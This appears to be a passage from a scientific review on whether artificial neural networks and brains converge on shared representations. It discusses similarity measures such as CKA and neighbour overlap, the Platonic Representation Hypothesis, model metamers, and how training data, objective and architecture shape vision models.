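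In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) used a drug to block nearly all neural spiking in zebrafish from 36 hours after fertilisation until the fish were six days old. After the drug washed out, the fish turned in the direction of moving stripes with 75 to 90% accuracy, compared with about 97% for normal fish, and their neurons had normal tuning. The treatment did some harm, since these fish swam less than half as often as normal ones. But the circuit did not need vision or spontaneous activity during development to choose the right direction, so only evolution could have fitted it to natural scenes. The result may not extend to orientation selectivity in mammals, whose cortex develops much more slowly.

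*Glutamatergic Retinal Waves* recommends changing the pattern of the waves without changing the amount of activity, which would be the most direct test for mammals. If the cortex learns edges from the waves, blurring their fronts should prevent orientation selectivity, even if the total firing and the pairwise correlations stay the same. If activity is only needed for growth, blurring should make little difference. Albert and colleagues suggest using drugs that change how easily cells join a wave (p in their model) or how much input they need to fire (t). In the model, changing p had more effect than changing t on how sharply the filters were tuned to angle.

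Researchers could test whether natural scenes shaped the waves by comparing species whose surroundings have different statistics. In mice, the waves may fit the outside world. *Retinal waves align the concentric orientation map in mouse superior colliculus* (Teh, Sibille and colleagues, 2023) models the superior colliculus, a visual area outside the cortex where preferred angles form rings around the centre of vision. In the model, the rings form because retinal waves tend to travel in one direction, and the rings match the way the scene flows past a moving mouse.

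Recordings from developing brains give mixed evidence. If spontaneous activity represents the scenes an animal should expect, it should come to resemble the activity that real scenes produce. Recordings from 16 sites in the cortex of young ferrets showed this, but *Spontaneous and evoked activity patterns diverge over development* reports that the two kinds of activity became less alike in larval zebrafish.

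## Measuring whether two systems share features

Comparisons between species mostly concern features that an experimenter can name in advance, such as a preferred angle. Nobody has a list of such features for the later layers of a large network or the higher visual areas of the brain. Researchers therefore show two systems the same inputs, record the activity in both and calculate how similar it is. Measures differ in which transformations they allow when matching one system's activity to the other's, so two systems can share features by one measure but not by another.

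### Three measures and one example

Suppose four pictures combine the outline of a cat or an elephant with the texture of cat fur or elephant skin. Let s be 0 for a cat's outline and 1 for an elephant's, and let t be 0 for fur and 1 for elephant skin. System A has two units with activities (s, 0.1t), and system B has two with (0.1s, t), so A responds mainly to shape and B mainly to texture.

*Linear prediction* estimates each unit of one system as a weighted sum of the other's units and scores the estimates on inputs left out of the fit. Multiplying A's first unit by 0.1 and its second by 10 gives B exactly, so the score is 1, although the two systems group the pictures in opposite ways. The measure also tests only one direction at a time, so A would still predict B perfectly if A had a hundred extra features that B lacked.

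*Comparison of similarity matrices* starts with the distance between every pair of inputs within each system and then correlates the two sets of distances. In A, two pictures that differ only in texture are 0.1 apart, while two that differ in shape are at least 1 apart. In B it is the other way round. The six distances in A and the six in B have a correlation of −0.49. A popular relative of this measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compares inner products instead of distances. If X and Y hold the two systems' activities, with one row per input and the average of each unit subtracted, then

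CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For A and B it is 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match.

*Overlap of nearest neighbours* finds the k inputs closest to each input i in each system, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and averages the share that the two sets have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

With k = 1, the furry cat's nearest neighbour is the cat with elephant skin in A and the furry elephant in B. The nearest neighbours of the other three pictures differ in the same way, so the overlap is 0.

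| Measure | Score for A and B | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | 1 | Any reversible linear map, including stretching |
| Similarity matrices | −0.49 (distances) or 0.02 (CKA) | Rotation, reflection and overall scale |
| Nearest neighbours | 0 | Any change that leaves each input with the same neighbours |

Neighbour overlap can also be the more lenient measure. Suppose one system places pictures of two cats at positions 0 and 1 on a line, two dogs at 10 and 11, and two cars at 100 and 101, and another system swaps the dogs with the cars. Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both systems, so the overlap is 1. But the correlation between the two systems' distances is about −0.09, because the cats are closer to the dogs in one system and closer to the cars in the other.

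Measured agreement also depends on the test inputs. In ordinary photographs, cats have fur and elephants have elephant skin, so s always equals t. Systems A and B then have identical distances between inputs, and every measure gives perfect agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues more generally that a representation depends on the test data as well as on the model, so the models' capacity alone is unlikely to explain why representations agree.

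### From convergent learning to the Platonic hypothesis

*Universality* is the claim that different capable systems come to represent the same features. In an early study, *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet from different random starts. Each classified 58.6% to 58.9% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. Li and colleagues then paired units across networks by the correlation between their activities. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst, so some features recurred and others had no single-unit counterpart. Groups of units often covered the same subspace in different networks but divided it along different directions, as the unstable features of sparse autoencoders do.

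In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues were tracing how features in image classifiers connect to form "circuits". They speculated that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, and called this universality.

The best-known version is broader still. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, photographs and text are the shadows, and the events in the world that produced them are the objects.

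Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by neighbour overlap and found that models that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than models that did poorly. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they measured how often pictures that were neighbours in the vision model had captions that were neighbours in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those in the vision models.

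They offer three reasons for convergence. Each added task or training example rules out some representations, so fewer remain that can handle everything. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to settle on simple solutions that fit the data, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks, which narrows the range further. But more than one representation may remain. For example, more tasks could not separate systems A and B above if a later layer computes weighted sums, because any weighted sum of A's units is also a weighted sum of B's.

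The Platonic hypothesis also differs from the claim that the data determine a feature, because it predicts the same features from different data. If a network trained on photographs and one trained on text converge, their common features depend on something that both kinds of data reveal. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that each event can be recovered from a sensor's observation of it. Under this assumption, the table of how often events occur together, relative to chance, is identical for every sensor. Captions don't meet the assumption, because many different photographs fit the same caption. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

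*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts the measured agreement between models but rejects the Platonic interpretation that their representations converge on a statistical model of reality. It argues that representations cannot do this because such a model is not itself a representation.

### Dimensions shared by networks and people

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) asked which parts of a network's activity recur in other networks. They examined three sets of networks: 20 that differed only in their random starting weights, 19 with different architectures, and nine trained on different tasks, such as classifying objects or estimating a picture's rotation. They divided each layer's activity into its principal components, more than 200,000 in all, and used linear prediction to estimate each component from every other network in the same set.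 A component's universality is the median correlation between these estimates and its actual values.

Most components had a universality near 0, and only a small minority came close to 1. Chen and Bonner then predicted the same components from brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs. The more universal a component was, the better the scans predicted it, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.68 in the three sets. Universal components also tend to have the most variance, which makes them easier to predict. When they accounted for this, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40.

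The universal components of the second-to-last layer grouped photographs by subject, such as people, food, animals and sports. Distances between photographs on these components correlated at 0.37 with distances between their captions, compared with 0.00 for the least universal components. The grouping by subject depends on training, since the components that untrained networks shared mostly captured coarse patterns of light and were much less similar to the brain.

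Linear prediction is the most lenient of the three measures, but Chen and Bonner found the same trends when they paired each component with a single unit in the other network. When they kept only each network's five or ten most universal components, the distances between photographs matched those in the brain as well as before or slightly better. However, a few high-variance components can dominate such distances, as shape does in system A. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people share a code with far more dimensions, most of which have little variance. Ten dimensions may therefore be enough for a good score but too few to describe what people share.

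In May 2026, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied a stricter test to the same collection of brain scans. They aligned the eight people's representations without telling the algorithm which scans came from the same image. Each person had seen thousands of images that nobody else in the study saw, most of them more than once. The method had three steps:

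1. For each person separately, learn a representation in which repeated views of one image give similar results.
2. Divide each person's representation into clusters, and match clusters between two people by how far each is from the others.
3. Find the rotation that best aligns the matched clusters, and refine it by repeatedly matching nearest neighbours.

A rotation cannot stretch anything, so the method can work only if the two clouds of points already have similar shapes. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested it on 515 images that all eight people had seen. After the rotation, matching one person's response against another person's responses identified the correct image 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Combining the rotations into one common space raised accuracy to 82%. Rotations learned from matched images reached 88%.

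The same experiments show how much a flexible fit can hide differences between two systems. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used matched images to map the activity of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, onto the brain representations. A map restricted to rotation and projection identified the correct image 24% of the time, and a flexible linear map did so 51% of the time. More than half of the flexible map's success depended on stretching and mixing DINOv2's dimensions.

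The study is limited evidence for universality. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used the same kind of encoder to produce all eight representations, and they acknowledge that this may have made the representations more similar. They also did not directly test whether distances are the same in different people. Finally, the eight people are very similar learners with broadly similar experience, so agreement among them supports only a narrow version of the claim.

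### Similarity that grows with network size

If larger networks agree more, the cause may be how agreement is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways in which network size alone raises an agreement score.

The number of units in each layer affects CKA, even when the layers are unrelated. Suppose that two layers of d units respond to n inputs with independent random activity. The true correlations between their units are zero, but the square of each measured correlation averages 1/(n − 1). CKA adds up these squares over all d² pairs of units, so unrelated layers have a CKA of roughly d/n when d is much smaller than n. With 1,000 images, that is about 0.01 for ten units and 0.1 for a hundred. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on the number of units.

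Comparing many layers can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 chance scores is well above their average.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network, so that each picture was paired with the wrong caption, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, the calibrated score is

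s_cal = max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

A raw score of 0.6 with τ = 0.5, for instance, becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned pictures. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's ability (correlation 0.86). Calibration reduced the correlation to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise with model size. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends only on short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models shared neighbours but differed in how close those neighbours were. They therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

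*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper added a global measure that ignores distances. For each system, it joins all n inputs with the n − 1 links that have the smallest total length (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links the two systems share. In the example with cats, dogs and cars, the systems share three of the five links, one within each kind, but join the kinds differently.

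On the same 204 pairs of models, the calibrated tree score generally rose with model ability, as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then gave each shared link the weight

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ),

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two systems after rescaling, and τ now sets how strictly the lengths must agree. A link that is 10% longer in one system has a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost 0 at τ = 0.01. At those three settings, the neighbour score kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and the tree score kept 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%. Some fall is inevitable, because a smaller τ penalises the same mismatch more. The stronger evidence is that the rise with model ability also weakened as the rule became stricter.

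You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, much more than on the distances between them. The evidence that models converge less on distances is stronger than the evidence that they agree globally. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This may partly explain why the tree score and neighbour overlap had a correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

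### Model metamers

All these measures use ordinary inputs such as photographs and captions. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead looked for inputs that a network cannot distinguish. They recorded a layer's activity for a natural image, then started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until it produced almost the same activity. The result is a *model metamer* of the original image. Every later layer also responds to the two images in nearly the same way, so the network gives both the same label.

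If people ignored the same differences as the network, they would see the same object in a metamer as in the original image. Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers into 16 categories. People usually recognised metamers from early layers, which looked much like the originals. Their accuracy fell close to chance on metamers from the last layers of ten standard vision networks, and many of these images looked like noise. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results.

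Neither training with labels nor a preference for texture explains the difference. Metamers were also mostly unrecognisable for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on images with altered textures to make them rely more on shape. *Adversarial training*, in which a network learns to classify images slightly altered to mislead it, made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than natural images.

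The usual comparisons with brains did not detect these differences. When Feather and colleagues ran their experiments, four of the first five vision networks they tested ranked among the top eleven on a standard benchmark for predicting brain activity. Across 26 vision models, benchmark scores did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the metamers. Comparing similarity matrices for the speech networks led to the same conclusion.

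Other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's metamers too, and they tended to fail on the same ones as people. Much of what a network ignores is therefore particular to that network. People may have similar peculiarities, but nobody can make metamers for a brain, because that would require access to its connections and responses. Metamers that look like noise are also well outside the training distribution, where the identifiability theorems do not guarantee agreement.

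### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues name their hypothesis after the *Umwelt*, the world as an animal perceives it. In their account, two systems have similar representations where their senses, inputs, goals and resources overlap, and differ elsewhere. The result is *partial alignment*, in which some systems share some representations. A few features may still be common to all animals, but only because they all face some of the same constraints.

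One explanation for the agreement among current networks is that similar human choices shaped their training. People took the training photographs, mostly of human surroundings, and chose the subjects and framing. People also named the categories, and researchers designed label-free training methods to produce representations useful for human tasks. Networks with different architectures may therefore have more in common than it seems, and studies that compare them with each other and with human brains cover only a small part of the range of possible systems.

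If every capable system is approaching one best representation, any differences between two systems reflect error or incomplete learning. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic and useful. For example, a network that recognises dog breeds and one that finds tumours detect different features, but neither has a better model of the world. People also differ from one another, and experience with reading, or even with Pokémon characters, may create new specialised brain areas.

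Defenders of universality can answer the point about training data with a preliminary analysis by Chen and Bonner, who compared networks with the same architecture and objective but separate training sets, including objects, complex scenes, faces and places. The networks still shared some components, and these were again the ones most similar to the brain. Agreement between vision and language models also supports universality, since language models can learn from text alone. But people produced both the text and the photographs, so neither result tests networks trained on data from outside the human Umwelt.

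Universalists can also argue that metamers support their view. If a network's peculiarities are not shared by other networks, and adversarial training removes some of them, they look more like flaws than adaptations to different circumstances. But five of the vision networks in Feather and colleagues' study had been trained on larger datasets, and people still could not recognise metamers from their last layers.

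A universalist can attribute almost any remaining difference to insufficient data or capacity, so a comparison at one size cannot settle whether features are universal. Bosch and colleagues suggest training networks on data, architectures and objectives that are much less human, to find where agreement stops. Network size would also have to vary. For example, researchers could train increasingly large networks on what a foraging bee sees, with a bee's tasks, and compare them with ordinary vision models on scenes that both can sense. If universality holds, the two families should become more alike as they grow. Bosch and colleagues expect systematic differences to remain, and doubt that more data and capacity would give a bee human representations. The comparison would need calibrated scores and a measure that does not allow arbitrary stretching, because a flexible linear fit could make the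 families look alike even if systematic differences remained.

Even a clear result from comparing bee and human features would not identify the cause, because bees' images, tasks and eyes all differ from ours. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* notes that training data and objective often affect how well a network matches brains and behaviour more than architecture does, but that nobody had established which of these drives agreement between networks.

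## Varying data, objective and architecture one at a time

To find out why networks agree, researchers can change the images, the objective or the architecture while keeping the other two as constant as possible.

### Which networks predict brain activity best?

Many of these comparisons measure networks against the brain. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* found that architecture alone gave a network some similarity to the brain, but that its layers matched the order of the brain's visual areas only after training on object recognition. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures using 62 pictures of objects. After training and fitting, all nine were good predictors of activity in the human inferior temporal cortex (IT), a high-level visual area.

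*What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* extended the comparison to 72 networks and 16 visual regions. Removing convolution made little difference. The training task had clear effects, and networks trained to categorise images or trained without labels did relatively well.

In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (2024), Conwell, Prince and colleagues compared 224 networks, grouped so that one property varied while the others stayed roughly constant. Networks with very different architectures predicted brain activity about equally well. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), the variety of a network's training images, or "visual diet", had the most consistent effect.

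This is stronger evidence for an effect of diet than against an effect of architecture. Conwell and colleagues note that many networks predicted the brain equally well even though their representations clearly differed, and they suspect that the usual fitting methods are too flexible. Diet had a visible effect even with these methods. The objective may also matter more under a stricter measure. *Only Brains Align with Brains* cites a study by Sartzetaki and colleagues that compared similarity matrices instead and found that networks trained on video best matched early visual areas, while semantic objectives were important for matching later ones.

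Two other comparisons suggest which training images work best. In *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues obtained better models of human vision by training on photographs chosen to suit human surroundings. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* trained the same architecture on images of objects, places or faces. The networks trained on broad sets of objects or places predicted category-selective brain areas better than the one trained only on faces.

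### Everyday photographs, satellite images and cells

All those diets consisted of ordinary photographs. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, went further. They trained the same vision transformer, with 300 million weights, from scratch on 10 million images of one of three types:

- everyday photographs from Instagram, street views and ImageNet
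- satellite images with a resolution of 0.6 metres
- microscope images of cells with fluorescent markers

The objective needs no labels, so it could stay the same for all three types.

Raugel and colleagues then used linear models to predict brain activity from each network's activity, using scans of eight people who had looked at natural scenes. They scored each network by the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity. Training raised the score whichever images the network learned from, but everyday photographs gave the highest score in most brain regions. This advantage was significant in both the primary visual cortex (V1) and IFSa, a distant prefrontal area (p < 0.001 for each).

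Early brain areas such as V1 respond before later ones, just as a network's early layers run before its late ones. The network trained on everyday photographs also had the layer order that best matched the brain's, both across regions and across time in magnetic recordings from four other people.

Raugel and colleagues conclude that satellite and cell images share enough low-level statistics with everyday scenes to start a network learning early visual features. This is plausible, since all three contain edges. However, they did not train a network on images without edges, such as Gaussian patterns with the same pairwise statistics, so we cannot tell which shared statistics produce these features. Networks trained on satellite or cell images also matched V1 less well than those trained on everyday scenes, so the shared statistics do not give a network everything that early visual areas represent.

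Part of that disadvantage may come from the test. The brain scans show responses to everyday scenes, which are unfamiliar to a network trained only on images of cells. The network could score low because it represents unfamiliar images badly, even if it shares some features with the brain. The experiment also used only one architecture and one objective, with one network for each type of image.

Among other networks in the study, trained on 1.7 billion everyday photographs, a fifty-fold increase in the number of weights raised the average score only from 0.096 to 0.107. Training another network of the same family tripled its score, from 0.03 to 0.09. That network reached half its final match with early visual areas much sooner than with prefrontal areas, so features resembling those of later areas seem to need more training.

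### Universality across 162 networks

A network can predict the brain well without agreeing with other networks. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (May 2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, measured agreement between networks directly. They showed 162 vision networks the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the second-to-last layer of each network. If zᵢ is a network's activity for photograph i, the similarity of two photographs is

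Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then approximated each matrix S by WWᵀ, where W has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a *dimension*, which gives every photograph a loading. A dimension for animals, for example, has high loadings for photographs of animals and loadings near zero for the rest.

To compare two networks, Mahner and colleagues paired their dimensions one to one. The agreement between paired dimensions w and v is

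s = (w · v)² / (‖w‖² ‖v‖²).

For example, if two dimensions have loadings of (3, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) on three photographs, then s = 6² / (10 × 5) = 0.72. A dimension's *universality score* is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 networks. Loadings are never negative, so even unrelated dimensions overlap a little. Mahner and colleagues estimated this overlap by shuffling the photographs and corrected for it.

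The 8,100 dimensions scored from about 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of one network agreed at only about 0.84, so the best score was 64% of the achievable maximum. Raw pixels, random noise and untrained networks scored near zero.

People could usually tell what the more universal dimensions represented. When volunteers looked at the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on a dimension, they found no pattern for 4% of the most universal dimensions, compared with 78% of the least universal. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs at least partly by meaning, such as food or household objects. However, the universal dimensions contributed no more to a network's similarity matrix than the others, which means that much of what each network represents is specific to that network.

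Mahner and colleagues then averaged the scores within each network and compared networks that differed mainly in one respect.

| Factor that varied | Networks compared | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 trained to classify ImageNet | Not significant; accounts for about 7% of the variance |
| Task | 23 with the same architecture and images | Significant; accounts for about 60% of the variance |
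| Type of label-free objective | 10 with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet | Large difference, but not significant (p = 0.065) |
| Use of captions in the objective | 9 trained on the same photographs | Not significant (p = 0.43) |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 with matched architectures | None detected |
| Collection of web photographs | 7 with the same architecture and objective | Less variation than among seven networks chosen at random |
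| Subject of the photographs | 4 with the same architecture and objective | 0.056 for faces only; 0.102 to 0.106 for varied objects |

Mahner and colleagues compared tasks using 23 networks, after leaving out two of the original 25 because each was the only one of its kind. Object and scene recognition produced the most universal dimensions, followed by tasks that involve three-dimensional structure, other geometric tasks, and two-dimensional tasks. Removing noise from an image came last. All these networks scored well below the typical network in the full set, perhaps because their tasks were narrow.

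A factor may still have an effect even if the result was not significant. The comparison of architectures does not rule out an effect of up to 29% of the variance, and the comparison of objectives with and without captions gave an estimate of 38% from only nine networks.

Networks with higher universality scores also better predicted activity recorded in the IT cortex of two macaques (correlation 0.74) and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (correlation 0.76). Differences between families of networks could explain some of this, but the pattern also held within single networks. The more universal half of a network's dimensions predicted people's choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the less universal half and 33% for guessing. Further training on human similarity judgements raised universality in eight of nine networks.

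### What the 162 networks have in common

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor, whether architecture, objective or training data, accounts for universality. They suggest that it comes from the visual world, which networks and brains share. But a comparison can detect the effect of a factor only if that factor varies enough, and nearly all the datasets consist of photographs that people took. The seven collections of web photographs are large samples from much the same distribution. If that distribution fixed the universal dimensions, we would expect networks trained on these collections to agree, as they did.

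A common input distribution therefore remains a possible cause. Results from networks trained on more unusual images fit this explanation. A network trained only on faces had about half the universality of those trained on varied objects, and the networks Raugel and colleagues trained on satellite and cell images matched the brain less well. Neither result is decisive, because face photographs are less varied as well as different, and the second result measures similarity to the brain rather than to other networks.

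The universality score also depends on which networks are in the set. If most of the 162 had been trained on faces, the dimensions useful for faces would have scored highest. A fairer test would train several architectures on satellite images and several on everyday photographs, then measure agreement within and between the two groups on both kinds of image. If the data determine the dimensions, networks should agree much more within each group than between groups, whatever their architecture.

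The networks in the task comparison shared images and architecture but differed in how universal their dimensions were. The data alone therefore cannot determine these dimensions for a class of learners that includes both networks trained to remove noise and networks trained to recognize objects, though they might for a narrower class.

Objectives can also affect which information remains in the last layers. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, sorted images by edge density, colour and texture. In the early layers of four networks, over 48% of an image's nearest neighbours shared one of these properties with it, compared with 15% by chance. The figure fell in the later layers of two classifiers, one convolutional and one a transformer. It stayed high in the other two networks, both transformers, one trained without labels and one trained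 to predict the next pixel. The objective explains this pattern better than the architecture, although the networks also differed in size.

Architecture can also influence whether a network learns coarse or fine features. Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026) found this in *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images* by training three kinds of network from scratch on biological images.

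### Texture, shape and a child's visual diet

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the claim that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture and people by shape, using pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work by Hermann and colleagues found that the training objective and alterations to the training images affected this preference more than architecture.

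Burgert and colleagues argue that the original test exaggerated the difference because the texture also covered the background and carried some colour and small pieces of shape. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which could have encouraged them to go by shape.

They therefore weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts local shape. A smoothing filter removes much of the texture while preserving edges. Twenty people and twelve networks sorted the altered photographs into 16 categories. The table gives their accuracy as a percentage of their accuracy on the originals.

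| System | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The ordinary ResNet50 depended mostly on local shape, not texture. Modern training, which runs longer and alters the images more heavily, reduced this dependence without changing the architecture. It therefore changes both the learning rule and the input distribution. CLIP, which learns from photographs and their captions, came closest to people.

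Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet50 on images from other fields. Networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. The labels changed along with the images, so either could explain these differences. For example, texture is useful for telling fields from residential areas, whatever the network's architecture.

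Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, changed only the images. Babies see a blurred, low-contrast and almost colourless world that gradually becomes clearer. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and altered the training photographs to match each age. For colour, they mixed a grey version with the original,

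I(t) = (1 − S(t)) I_grey + S(t) I_colour,

where S(t) rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. They simulated poor acuity by blurring the image. For contrast, they split it into waves of different frequencies and deleted those too weak for a person of that age to see.

Lu and colleagues tested the networks on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The shape score is the proportion of answers that follow shape, out of all answers that follow either shape or texture. Adults score about 0.96. A ResNet-50 trained normally on 1.5 million photographs scored 0.34. With the developmental diet, it scored 0.70 when they chose settings that favoured accuracy and 0.90 when they chose settings that favoured shape. The network with the accuracy settings was also slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the normally trained one (65.0% compared with 63.0%).

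The diet raised the shape score in eight other architectures, including transformers, and in networks trained without labels, so the effect of the images is fairly general. The diet also improved results on a different test, in which networks had to find large shapes hidden in the layout of a scene. ResNet-50 found 36% of them with the diet and 9% without it. Another ResNet-50, trained on photographs with altered textures, found only 14%, even though such training gives high shape scores on the conflict test.

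The contrast change, which deleted weak waves, had the largest effect. On its own it raised the shape score from 0.34 to 0.73, while blur alone raised it only to 0.41. All three changes together raised it to 0.85. Lu and colleagues' explanation for the contrast effect is that strong, coarse waves contain an object's overall outline, while weak ones contain mostly texture.

The order of the images also mattered. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network was trained on the same mixture of clear and degraded images in random order, it relied less on shape. The input distribution over all of training was unchanged, so p(x) alone does not determine how much the network relies on shape. A full description of the data would also have to include when each input appears in training.

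*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) applied a similar diet to label-free learning from videos of objects, adding the smooth changes that infants see over short periods. Its networks also became more robust to degraded images. These experiments show that such a diet is enough to give networks a preference for shape, but they don't show that it causes the same preference in people. Children born with cataracts provide some evidence about people. According to Lu and colleagues, they can have lasting difficulty recognising configurations after surgery, perhaps because they missed the usual gradual development.

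### Face-selective units and the recognition of faces

Baek and colleagues found a weak preference for faces in an untrained network. They note that networks with random weights can also support some image classification and restore corrupted images. A network with an architecture suited to images can therefore do a good deal before learning starts.

Stronger selectivity depends on training but not on face labels. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes networks trained on ImageNet with *contrastive learning*, which makes a network respond similarly to altered copies of one photograph and differently to different photographs. These networks developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. Very few units preferred bodies, although the human brain has extensive areas for them. The paper suggests that ImageNet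 contains too little variety in poses and social interactions. It proposes changing the images, for example by blurring every face, while keeping the architecture and objective constant.

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained to recognise objects were poor at identifying individual faces, and networks trained on faces were poor at recognising objects. Networks trained on both tasks developed largely separate systems for faces and objects, though nothing in their design made them do so. Other categories also separated, to varying degrees.

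Dobs and colleagues suggest that the brain's face areas arose for the same reason, as a good solution to the combined problem of recognising faces and everything else. On this account, a learner develops a specialised system only if it sees faces and also has to tell them apart. The face and object networks differed in both images and task, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. One could separate them by training two networks on the same photographs of people, one to name the person and the other to name the clothing.

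### Actions and the best sensory code

An animal's objective includes what it does with its senses. In *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, Salinas (2006) argues that the actions an animal needs to take can determine the best sensory code even when its surroundings stay the same. For example, some grasshopper auditory neurons carry the most information about brief transitions within grasshopper songs, which are a small part of what the animals hear but important for recognising the songs.

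Salinas's model concerns *tuning curves*, which describe how a neuron's average response depends on a stimulus. Some have a peak, as when a neuron prefers one angle. Others are *monotonic*, meaning that they always rise or always fall, as when a neuron responds more to louder sounds. In the model, sensory neurons drive a larger number of motor neurons. The response of motor neuron α to stimulus k is

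R_αk = Σᵢ w_αi r_ik,

where r_ik is the response of sensory neuron i and w_αi is the strength of its connection. The sensory code is good if these weighted sums can come close to the desired motor responses F_αk.

What matters about the desired responses is how they are correlated across stimuli:

Φ_kl = (1/N) Σ_α F_αk F_αl,

where N is the number of motor neurons. Suppose there are M equally common stimuli and only one sensory neuron, whose tuning curve is an eigenvector of Φ with eigenvalue λ. With the best possible connections, the error is

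E = [(1 − λ/M)ρ + 1] / (ρ + 1),

where ρ is the neuron's ratio of signal to noise. The eigenvalues add up to M. With M = 10 and ρ = 4, the error is 0.36 if the desired responses are so alike that λ = 8, but 0.92 if they are so varied that λ = 1. The best tuning curve is the eigenvector with the largest λ, so the required actions determine its shape.

Salinas then used a computer to find the best sets of two, four and eight tuning curves. The best curves had peaks when the desired motor responses went up and down across the range of stimuli, and were monotonic when the desired responses were monotonic. Noise and stimulus probabilities were the same in both cases. Changing the probabilities alone never produced monotonic curves.

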